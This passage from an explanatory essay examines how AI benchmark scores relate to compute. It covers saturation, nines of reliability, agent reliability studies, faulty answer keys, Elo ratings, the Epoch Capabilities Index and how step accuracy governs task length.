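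van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackle the flat part directly by giving models hints. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. On GSM8K without hints, models trained with less than about 10^22 FLOP were indistinguishable from zero. With half the words of the solution visible, every model above 9 × 10^18 FLOP scored over 7%, and larger models generally did better. So the small models did differ in ability, but the original test was too hard to show it.

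Giving a model more of a hint affects its score in much the same way as making the model larger, so van Adrichem and colleagues fit a single curve to both and then set the hint to zero to predict scores without hints. Using models of at most 10^20 FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times more compute to within three points of its actual 25.9%. An ordinary fit to the same models missed by 13 points. The hints for the GSM8K forecast came from a stronger model that had seen the solutions and nudged the choice of each token. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. However, the method generally needs worked solutions, and continuing from half a solution may not take quite the same skills as finding one.

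*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how a model's scores will develop, instead of using a single formula. It reports an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews the dispute, concludes that carefully chosen metrics remove some but not all of the irregularity.

Even a curve that fits well reflects the methods in use at the time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models to estimate the best score that developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. This score again followed an S-shaped curve against log compute. On four of six benchmarks, the curve for one period also fitted the next period's models well. On hard maths problems, the curve kept moving up, so the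 same pre-training compute gave a higher score in later periods. Better fine-tuning is a likely reason, because models with only pre-training fell well short of the best scores in maths but came close to them on knowledge tests.

### Why scores level off

Scores level off at the top of the S because no model can score above 100%. The ceiling may be slightly lower if the answer key contains mistakes. In the table above, the final 100-fold increase in compute adds 5 points on five-token answers, 15 on 20-token answers and 23 on 100-token answers. The models and the compute are the same in all three cases. Someone who saw only the results for five-token answers would conclude that returns were running out, but on 100-token answers the gains per doubling have only just reached their peak.

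According to QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. The tier is the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The next model can gain at most 2.4 points, or about one more problem, however much better it is.

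The simple formula also can't explain the speed of this climb. With an α of 0.15, going from 5% to 97.6% would take nearly 100 trillion times as much compute. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would have risen less than sevenfold in that time. The change in the problem set makes the comparison inexact, but it can't account for a gap that large. Ability in advanced mathematics must have improved much faster than the scaling law for general text would predict, presumably because of better training methods and more inference compute.

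ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave, shows how much a score can depend on the test set-up. A harness is the software that presents the task to a model, carries out its actions and manages what it can see of its earlier work. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. On a chart of scores against training compute, the first result would place the model partway up the curve and the second would place it at the ceiling. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but neither measures the model's ability independently of the harness.

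A saturated score shows that a model can do nearly everything on the test under the conditions used. Researchers can also use it as a fixed target for measuring efficiency, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet's accuracy. But they can't use it to tell whether further compute has stopped helping, because a model that had barely mastered the questions and a far more capable one would both score close to 100%.

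## What changes when errors are counted instead of correct answers?

A model that goes from 98% to 99% accuracy makes half as many errors. Accuracy and the error rate both change by one percentage point, but that point is about 1% of the starting accuracy and 50% of the starting error rate. Near the top of a benchmark, accuracy can therefore look flat while the error rate keeps falling by a steady proportion.

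Nines of reliability measure these ratios on a logarithmic scale:

nines = −log₁₀(error rate)

Halving the error rate always adds 0.30 nines, wherever the model starts.

| Accuracy | Errors per 100,000 attempts | Nines | Training compute relative to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2,000 | 1.7 | about 1/90 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 3 | 3 million |
| 99.99% | 10 | 4 | 10^13 |
| 99.999% | 1 | 5 | 3 × 10^19 |

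### What another nine costs in compute

The last column of the table follows from a formula that Fogelson and colleagues derive from the Gompertz curve, on which accuracy is e^(−LT) for a reducible loss of L per token and an answer of T tokens. When LT is small, e^(−LT) is close to 1 − LT, so

error rate ≈ LT

A model with a reducible loss of 0.0001 nats per token would fail on about 1% of 100-token answers. Substituting the scaling law for loss, L = AC^(−α), gives

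nines ≈ α log₁₀ C − log₁₀(AT)

The number of nines in a model's reliability (two for 99%, three for 99.9%) rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Longer answers lower the line without changing its slope, and an answer ten times as long has one fewer nine.

Halving the error rate therefore takes as much additional compute as halving the reducible loss, about 90 times the compute on Hoffmann's exponents or 50 times on Besiroglu's corrected constants. Cutting the error rate tenfold, which adds a nine to accuracy (from 90% to 99%, for example), takes about three million times the compute, or 400,000 times on the corrected constants. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the three-million-fold increase would take a little over nine years. If the compute needed for a given performance also halves every eight months, the same improvement would take just under six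 years.

The derivation treats each token as an independent draw, but real mistakes cluster because a model that misreads a question gets many tokens wrong at once. Clustering reduces the number of failed answers for a given number of wrong tokens, but halving the errors still takes 90 times the compute if the degree of clustering stays the same as models improve. The derivation also assumes a negligible floor, meaning that an ideal model would make no errors. If 0.1% of the questions had no clear answer, no amount of compute would raise a model's accuracy above 99.9%. Finally, α comes from general text, and scores on advanced mathematics have risen far faster than it predicts. The 90-fold figure follows from the scaling law under these assumptions, and nobody has measured it directly.

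*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) estimated similarly steep compute requirements, including for reducing error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It concluded that, if current trends held, limits on computing power would soon put important benchmark milestones out of reach, and it expected these limits to push researchers towards methods that need less compute. Hernandez and Brown's finding of a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy shows that such methods were already arriving. But if each halving of the error rate takes 90 times as much compute, a 44-fold saving is not enough for one halving.

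The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has a rule that sounds more encouraging, the "march of nines". *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) reports it as saying that each further nine takes roughly as much engineering effort as the one before. This fits the formula only if effort means something like doublings of compute, or years of work while compute grows exponentially, because each nine takes about three million times as many FLOP as the last. Karpathy's rule also explains why progress can feel slow to someone watching accuracy, because the same effort adds 9 percentage points between 90% and 99%, then 0.9 points, then 0.09.

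### When errors are the right thing to count

The error rate is a good measure when every failure does about the same harm and nobody catches it. Over a million unsupervised queries, a model with 99.9% accuracy fails 1,000 times and one with 99.999% accuracy fails 10 times. The second model does a hundredth of the harm, although its accuracy is less than a tenth of a percentage point higher.

If a person checks the work, halving the errors may save very little time. In Liang's model, human effort includes checking time, which grows with the amount of output, and correction time, which grows with the number of errors. Suppose checking a task takes one minute and fixing a failure takes 20. With 2% errors the average is 1.4 minutes per task, and with 1% errors it is 1.2, a saving of only 14%. Removing every error would save only another 0.2 minutes. The large saving comes when the model is reliable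 enough for the person to stop checking, so the nine of reliability that makes this possible may be worth much more than those before it.

Failures also differ in severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe two hypothetical agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools) that manage files with 80% accuracy. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes permanently deletes documents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that agents commonly have mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. A model could cut its error rate tenfold by eliminating harmless failures and be hardly any safer.

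How often a system fails depends on who is using it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. A language model likewise has no single error rate, because users ask for different things. A benchmark's error rate applies to its own mix of questions, which are often chosen to be hard.

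### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more accurate. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

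A reliability score between 0 and 1 combines the results by averaging an agent's consistency across repeated runs, its robustness to rewording and technical faults, and its predictability, which depends on how well the agent's confidence matches its success. Safety is reported separately because an average could hide rare catastrophes.

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, more than how often it fails. For each task, it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of solving every task scores about 0.04, although both have the same accuracy. The first is much easier to use, because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

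Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. *Princeton's AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, but reliability scores only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Some of this gap comes from the choice of scale. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of 20.5% and a reliability of 0.70 on τ-bench for that model, one of the oldest in the study. Its *Agent* page lists 79.5% and 0.89 for GPT-5.5, one of the newest. Accuracy nearly quadrupled, while reliability rose by about a quarter. But measured as shortfalls from a perfect score, the two improved at fairly similar rates, with the failure rate falling by 74% and the reliability shortfall by 63%.

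Outcome consistency also makes weak agents look better than they are. A task scores 1 if the agent always fails it or always solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. As an agent gradually learns a task, its consistency on that task therefore falls until it succeeds half the time, and then rises. The tracker's least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the scores of ten of the other 14 agents.

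These objections don't explain the results on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Rewording the instructions still lowers many agents' scores, which is a practical problem whichever scale is used to measure it. But the study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, so the lag could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

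Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject this forecast because, like Karpathy, they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. They think autonomous agents in high-stakes work need three to five nines of accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They call their findings tentative, and their experiments can't settle this part of the argument because five runs of a few dozen customer-service tasks are far too few to tell three nines from five.

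### Measuring very rare failures

A model that answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake could still have an error rate as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it would take about ten million runs to estimate an error rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size.

Their solution was to search where failures are likely. They took problems from GSM8K, a school maths test, and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They counted a version as a failure when the model's most common answer across repeated attempts was wrong. In one problem about juggling, about 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue, because the model repeatedly made mistakes when multiplying by 2/7. Such patterns are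 evidence against treating errors as independent.

The cross-entropy method starts with a random sample of versions and finds which names and numbers tend to produce failures. It then samples those names and numbers more often and repeats the process. To correct for the extra sampling, it gives those failures less weight. For example, if a fraction appears in 10% of all versions but 50% of the sample, each failure involving it counts as one-fifth of a failure.

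In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same precision. It also separated models that would look equally good on an ordinary test. On one problem, two models with accuracies above 99.9% had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a 2.4-fold difference.

Despite the title, most of the error rates that Kim and colleagues measured were between 0.01% and 0.1%, or three to four nines of reliability. They left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to study. The method also works best when researchers can vary a task systematically and check the answers automatically. This is possible for school maths but would be much harder for negotiations between an AI agent and an airline passenger.

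### How wrong answer keys limit the count

If a test marks correct answers as wrong on a share f of its questions, a perfect model scores 1 − f, so the highest score the test can measure is −log₁₀(f) nines. That limit is two nines if 1% of the questions are mismarked and 1.3 if 5% are.

Errors in the answer key also make progress look slower than it is. Suppose 5% of the key is wrong and a model's true error rate falls from 4% to 2% and then to 1%. Its measured error rate falls from 8.8% to 6.9% and then to 5.95%. The true error rate halves each time, but the measured rate falls by 22% and then by only 14%, so a researcher who trusted the key would see diminishing returns that were caused by its errors.

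Real benchmarks can be much worse than this. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix problems in real software projects and grades their solutions with automatic tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all the unaudited problems are sound. A perfect model that failed all 82 would score about 84%, or 0.8 nines. It could score higher if its solutions happened to suit the faulty tests, or if it had seen the expected solutions before. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a very high score might partly reflect memory.

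Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version. Some errors probably didn't, so the true limit was higher. The new Tier 4 set still limits what can be measured, because it has only 43 problems. A model that misses one of them scores 1.6 nines, and a model that misses none could have almost any low error rate.

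Rabanser and colleagues directly observed the effect of a faulty answer key. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so they used only the other 26. Every agent was more accurate on this cleaner set. Predictability also improved, because a wrong key makes an agent look overconfident when it confidently gives a correct answer.

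## Do Elo ratings and capability indices measure ability in equal steps?

Any fixed test eventually becomes too easy. Researchers can avoid this limit by rating models on their results against one another, as chess federations rate players, or by combining many tests of different difficulty into one index. Both kinds of score tend to rise by a fixed number of points each time compute is multiplied by a given amount. The points are equal steps in the narrow sense that each one multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, but they aren't necessarily equal gains in ability.

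### From odds to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model gives every player a strength, γ. The chance that player i beats player j is

P = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A player with a strength of 3 therefore beats a player with a strength of 1 in three games out of four. An Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that a tenfold ratio in strength equals 400 points:

r = 400 log₁₀ γ

Putting this into the first equation gives the usual Elo formula:

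P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of games, a lead of 400 means 91% and a lead of 800 means 99%.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that if a player's rating rises by c points for each tenfold increase in compute, its strength grows as compute to the power c/400. Strength therefore grows faster than compute when c is above 400 and more slowly when c is below 400.

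### One set of games, three kinds of returns

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two sides of the board. The models learned by playing against themselves, using the AlphaZero algorithm. Jones varied the board size from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of the models during training, and had these snapshots play about 700 million games.

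The best rating for a given amount of training compute rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute. It stopped rising when the models matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. The Elo scale has no maximum, but perfect play limits the ratings in any one game because more compute cannot improve on it. The compute needed to play perfectly rose sevenfold with each one-step increase in board size.

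With a slope of 500 points, strength grows as C^1.25, where C is compute. The table shows this for a player below the ceiling, along with the player's results against an opponent whose rating is fixed at 500.

| Relative compute | Elo rating | Strength | Wins per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 53 |
| 10 | 500 | 18 | 500 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 316 | 947 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 5,623 | 997 |

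The rating shows log-linear returns, rising 500 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Strength shows increasing returns even per FLOP, because each additional FLOP adds about 1.8 times as much strength after a tenfold increase as before. Wins show saturating returns, since the last tenfold increase adds only 50 wins per 1,000 games, though it also cuts losses from 53 to 3. Once the player wins nearly every game, each tenfold increase adds about 1.25 nines of reliability, compared with 0.15 under the formula for language models in the previous section.

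Jones also gives a simpler rule, that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The same thing would happen if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute and the highest number won. Jones suggests that Hex players may have something like a pool of strategies proportional to their compute, but says the match could be a coincidence. Neumann and Gros observe that winning two-thirds of games implies an exponent of exactly 1, while Jones's data implies about 1.3. With an exponent of 1.25, the player with twice the compute would win 70% of games. This is a small difference in win rate, but an exponent of 1 means constant marginal returns in strength, while a higher exponent means increasing ones.

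### Is Hex typical?

Other games give much lower exponents. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero models on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied decades of chess and Go programs. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*.

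| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Exponent for strength | Chance of winning with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Chess | 242 | 0.61 | 60% |
| Go | 246 | 0.62 | 61% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 60% |

Only Hex is above the 400-point line. In the other games, each additional FLOP adds less strength than the one before, although each doubling of compute still adds more than the last. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex differs. They suggest the cause could be the game itself or Jones's decision to make the neural networks deeper as well as wider.

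The other exponents may be similar partly by accident, because they are not all for the same input. The chess and Go figures are for compute used during play, and the rest are for training compute. The two kinds of compute can partly replace each other. In Hex, Jones found that ten times more training compute let a model reach the same rating with about 15 times less compute per move.

The chess figure is also a historical correlation. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in the performance of chess programs between 1957 and 2019 to computing power. But algorithms improved over the same period, so the calculation probably credits computing power with some of their effect. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue.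 Deep Blue's designers estimated that a tenfold increase in speed added 200 points, somewhat less than the historical figure.

Thompson and colleagues found that linear improvements required exponential growth in computing power, which they contrast with the usual assumption in economic theory that output is a power law in its inputs. For chess and Go, the contrast comes from the choice of scale. Because Elo is a logarithmic measure of strength, a straight line in Elo against log compute is equivalent to a power law in strength against compute, with an exponent of about 0.6.

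### Ratings for a game with one player

Starpilot and Craftax don't have opponents, so Zheng and colleagues simulated matches. They ran every agent on the same 1,024 versions of a game and compared the agents in pairs. The agent that scored more points on a version won that match, and a tie counted as half a win. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results and gave an agent that acts at random a rating of zero.

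These Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line against log compute. The usual measure, the average number of points an agent collects, rose much less regularly. In Starpilot, a straight line fitted the average at small scales but predicted larger runs poorly, and in Craftax it didn't fit even the small runs. Points reflect the game designers' decisions about what to reward, so an agent can learn a lot before its score changes much. Elo ratings depend only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the rewards.

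Elo ratings ignore the margin of victory. An agent that always scores 101 points beats one that always scores 100 in every match, so its rating lead has no upper limit even though it scores only 1% more points. A large Elo gap can therefore mean that one agent is slightly but very consistently better.

The straight line was less reliable at higher compute. Zheng and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP, and its predictions for 10^19 FLOP were about 80 points too high in both games. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added only about 100 points, less than half the fitted rate. This may not be a true slowdown, because the researchers tried several model sizes at smaller compute budgets but only one, chosen in advance, at the largest.

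Larger models sometimes earn lower Elo ratings. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that ratings in checkers and in Oware, a traditional board game, first rose with model size and then fell. The Oware models hadn't reached perfect play, since others trained with different settings earned higher ratings. The largest models had become better at judging late-game positions, which were unusually common in training but mattered less, and worse at judging important early ones. An earlier paper by Neumann and Gros had found that a network's loss on positions labelled by a game-solving program was a poor guide to how its playing strength would scale, so a lower loss doesn't always mean stronger play.

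### How the pool of opponents matters

A single rating per player works only if results are transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule. If three players always chose rock, paper and scissors respectively, they would all have the same rating after a round-robin tournament. The ratings would predict even matches, but in each pairing the same player would always win.

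Even in games without such cycles, a rating depends on who took part. If every model in a pool has learned the same style of play, a new model can gain hundreds of points by exploiting a shared weakness and still do badly against players outside the pool. Neumann and Gros tested for this in Connect Four. They created new opponents by adding different amounts of randomness to a program that plays perfectly. When they rated the models only on games against these opponents, strength grew with model size at almost the same rate as before. This is good evidence that the choice of pool did not distort the Connect Four result, but few real tasks have a perfect player to check against.

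Chatbot leaderboards such as LMArena calculate ratings from people's votes between two models' answers, so a rating depends on the voters and their questions as well as on the other models. A gain of 100 points means that people prefer the new model more often, but not necessarily because it is more capable.

### From opponents to test questions

Item response theory applies the same idea to exams by treating each question as an opponent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes it as statistical methods for estimating test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, from a record of who answered what correctly. In its simplest form, the difference between ability and difficulty determines the chance of a correct answer, through the same logistic curve as in the Elo formula.

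Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted this method to whole benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses their approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability (not compute), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If ten more index points quadruple the odds of a correct answer on some benchmark, a model that starts at 20% would rise to 50%, 80% and then 94% with successive ten-point gains, although these three steps are equal on the index.

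Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Not every model had a score on every benchmark. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B and another has scores on B and C, the shared benchmark lets the researchers place both models on the same scale. Many developers publish only overall scores, so Ho and colleagues used those instead of results on individual questions. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index.

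The scores alone determine neither the zero nor the size of a unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling all these values while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities. One index point is therefore one-twentieth of the gap between those two models.

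A single number also hides differences in what models are good at, much as an Elo rating hides cases where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, but several did worse on a benchmark that tests working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph benchmark. An index built mainly from coding tests would therefore rank the companies differently. The overall rate of progress was less sensitive to the choice of tests. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 random subsets of the benchmarks, the annual gain was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

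### The link to compute

Within a family of models that share the same training recipe, Ho and colleagues model capability as a straight line against log compute:

capability = k ln(compute) + constant

The average value of k across three generations of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. The estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 0.84 units, so one unit equals roughly 24 points on the public index. At that rate, doubling compute adds about 3 points and increasing it tenfold adds about 9.

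With training compute growing fivefold a year, that comes to 6 or 7 points a year, less than half the 14 points a year the index has recently gained. But the estimate of k is rough. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three generations, each with only four models, and all of those models are older and much weaker than today's best.

The straight line is also partly a product of the method. The framework uses no compute data, so in principle it could have produced a different relationship. But Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve partly because benchmark scores were already known to follow one when plotted against log compute. If scores are a logistic function of log compute, a method that reverses the logistic function will produce a straight line.

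On the Gompertz curve that Krajewski and colleagues used to predict benchmark scores from compute, a small percentage increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer about 4.6 times as much at 1% accuracy as at 99%. A logistic index would therefore show smaller gains per doubling of compute as a test becomes easier for models, even though the reducible loss falls by the same percentage with each doubling.

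Elo gains translate into a single power law for strength, but when index gains are converted by taking the exponential of capability, the exponent of the resulting power law depends on the benchmark. With the average k, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, like WinoGrande, and by about 7 on one with a slope of 5. Whether the odds of success grow faster or slower than compute therefore depends on which benchmark is used.

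### Has progress accelerated?

The recent rate of 14 points a year is more than twice the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in the data from 1 September 2026, at 162.5 (90% interval: 159.3 to 165.8).

Ho and colleagues had found an earlier sign of acceleration. In their data, progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration. When they applied the method to artificial data with steady progress, they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The finding was therefore weak evidence by itself, though the longer run of data since then makes a real change more likely.

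Smoothly stretching or squeezing a scale can bend a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sudden break or change which of two models is better. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, which set the record that month for models without reasoning, scored 135.2. Their 90% intervals don't overlap, so reasoning models were clearly ahead soon after they arrived, however the scale is spaced.

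The claim that progress has since been more than twice as fast is less certain. The older trend covers scores from about 126 to 138 and the newer one from about 137 to 162, so the comparison is between mostly different parts of the scale. If a point above 137 represented slightly less than half as much ability as a point below 137, the same results would show steady progress after an initial jump.

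### Is a point at 130 the same as a point at 160?

No single benchmark can reliably show whether an index point represents the same improvement at 130 as at 160, because a test that suits models at 130 is usually too easy for models at 160. The comparison depends on a chain of overlapping tests. Suppose an easy test separates models between 120 and 145, and a hard one separates models between 135 and 165. Both tests separate models between 135 and 145, so those models' results show how many index points a given improvement on the hard test represents. The index then applies the same conversion to models at 160, which only the hard test can separate. Any error in the conversion affects every score above the overlap.

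The published intervals reflect some of this uncertainty. In Epoch AI's data, the interval is about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6, and over 6 points wide for Claude Fable 5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because their scores are fixed by definition. But the intervals come from refitting the same logistic model to resampled data, so they don't account for the possibility that the curve is the wrong shape. Ho and colleagues also warn that the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably overestimated, because few models have done well on them yet.

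The shape of the curve can greatly affect the implied gaps in ability. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the first four score 10%, 30%, 80% and 98% on the same test. The table shows the gaps between successive models that three different curves would imply, with the first gap set to 1.

| Assumed curve | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line between 0% and 100% | 1 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
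| Logistic | 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Gompertz | 1 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

On the straight line, progress speeds up and then drops below its original rate. On the logistic curve it speeds up a little, and on the Gompertz curve it speeds up a lot. Combining many tests reduces this disagreement, because a model near the top of one test can be near the middle of another, where the choice of curve matters less. Some disagreement remains, and the available scores give little basis for choosing a curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the two versions predicted held-out scores almost equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation.

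The logistic assumption does constrain the index, because one set of capability scores must fit every benchmark with a curve of the same basic shape. Stretching the top of the index would give the curves for hard benchmarks a different shape from the curves for easy ones. This is a reason to prefer the original spacing as the simplest description of the scores, but a weaker reason to think that equal steps on the index are equal amounts of ability.

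A similar question arises for Elo ratings, but it can be tested more directly. If A beats B at ten to one and B beats C at ten to one, the logistic curve predicts that A will beat C at 100 to one. A model in which each player's performance varies along a bell curve predicts about 263 to one. Researchers could distinguish the two by having A and C play enough games. In practice, games between very unequal players provide little information. The weakest of Neumann and Gros's Connect Four models was almost 1,200 points below a perfect player, so it should have won about one game in 1,000, and several models never won.

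Even if the logistic curve were exactly right, an index point could be harder to gain, or bring in more revenue, at 160 than at 130. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* notes that the Epoch index, unlike METR's time horizon, has no link to a quantity with a meaning outside the tests. This lets the index combine many benchmarks but makes its scores harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues tried to supply a link by comparing their scores with METR's results. They found that capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), so each equal step in capability corresponded to multiplying task length by about the same factor. This relationship makes the index easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether going from one-minute to two-minute tasks is as large a gain in ability as going from one-week to two-week tasks.

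## Why can small gains in step accuracy lead to much longer tasks?

A model that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. Raising step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore gives the model the same chance of success on a task ten times as long. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, are equally likely at every step and can't be corrected. Real tasks can violate all of these assumptions.

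### The formula for task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the relation between step accuracy and task length from these assumptions. As with an answer made up of many tokens, the chance of completing H steps is p^H, where p is now the step accuracy. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

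| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When step accuracy is close to 100%, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length, and raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by ten. An extra 0.01 percentage points of accuracy adds 0.7 steps at 99% and 77 steps at 99.9%.

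Task length can keep doubling while the gains in step accuracy shrink. For a model to go from completing 10-step tasks to completing tasks of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 steps at 50% success, its step accuracy must rise from 93.3% to 96.6%, 98.3%, 99.1%, 99.6% and 99.8%. Each doubling takes about half as many percentage points as the one before. If the doublings came at regular intervals, step accuracy would level off on a chart while task length grew exponentially.

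Doubling the task length still requires halving the error rate. If that takes about 90 times as much compute, as the scaling law for loss implied, then each additional FLOP adds less length than the one before.

A LessWrong post, *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, starts from a different premise, that accuracy on single steps rises by a fixed amount with each multiplication of compute. A commenter, nostalgebraist, supplied the formula for length and pointed out that length then grows faster than linearly. Suppose accuracy rises by three points with every tenfold increase in compute, from 90% to 93%, 96% and 99%. The length at 50% success then rises from 6.6 steps to 9.6, 17 and 69, growing by a larger factor each time. Accuracy can't rise another three points, because it would exceed 100%. The premise therefore has to fail just as the gains in length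 become very large, so it can't support a forecast of very long tasks.

### Adding up numbers from a dictionary

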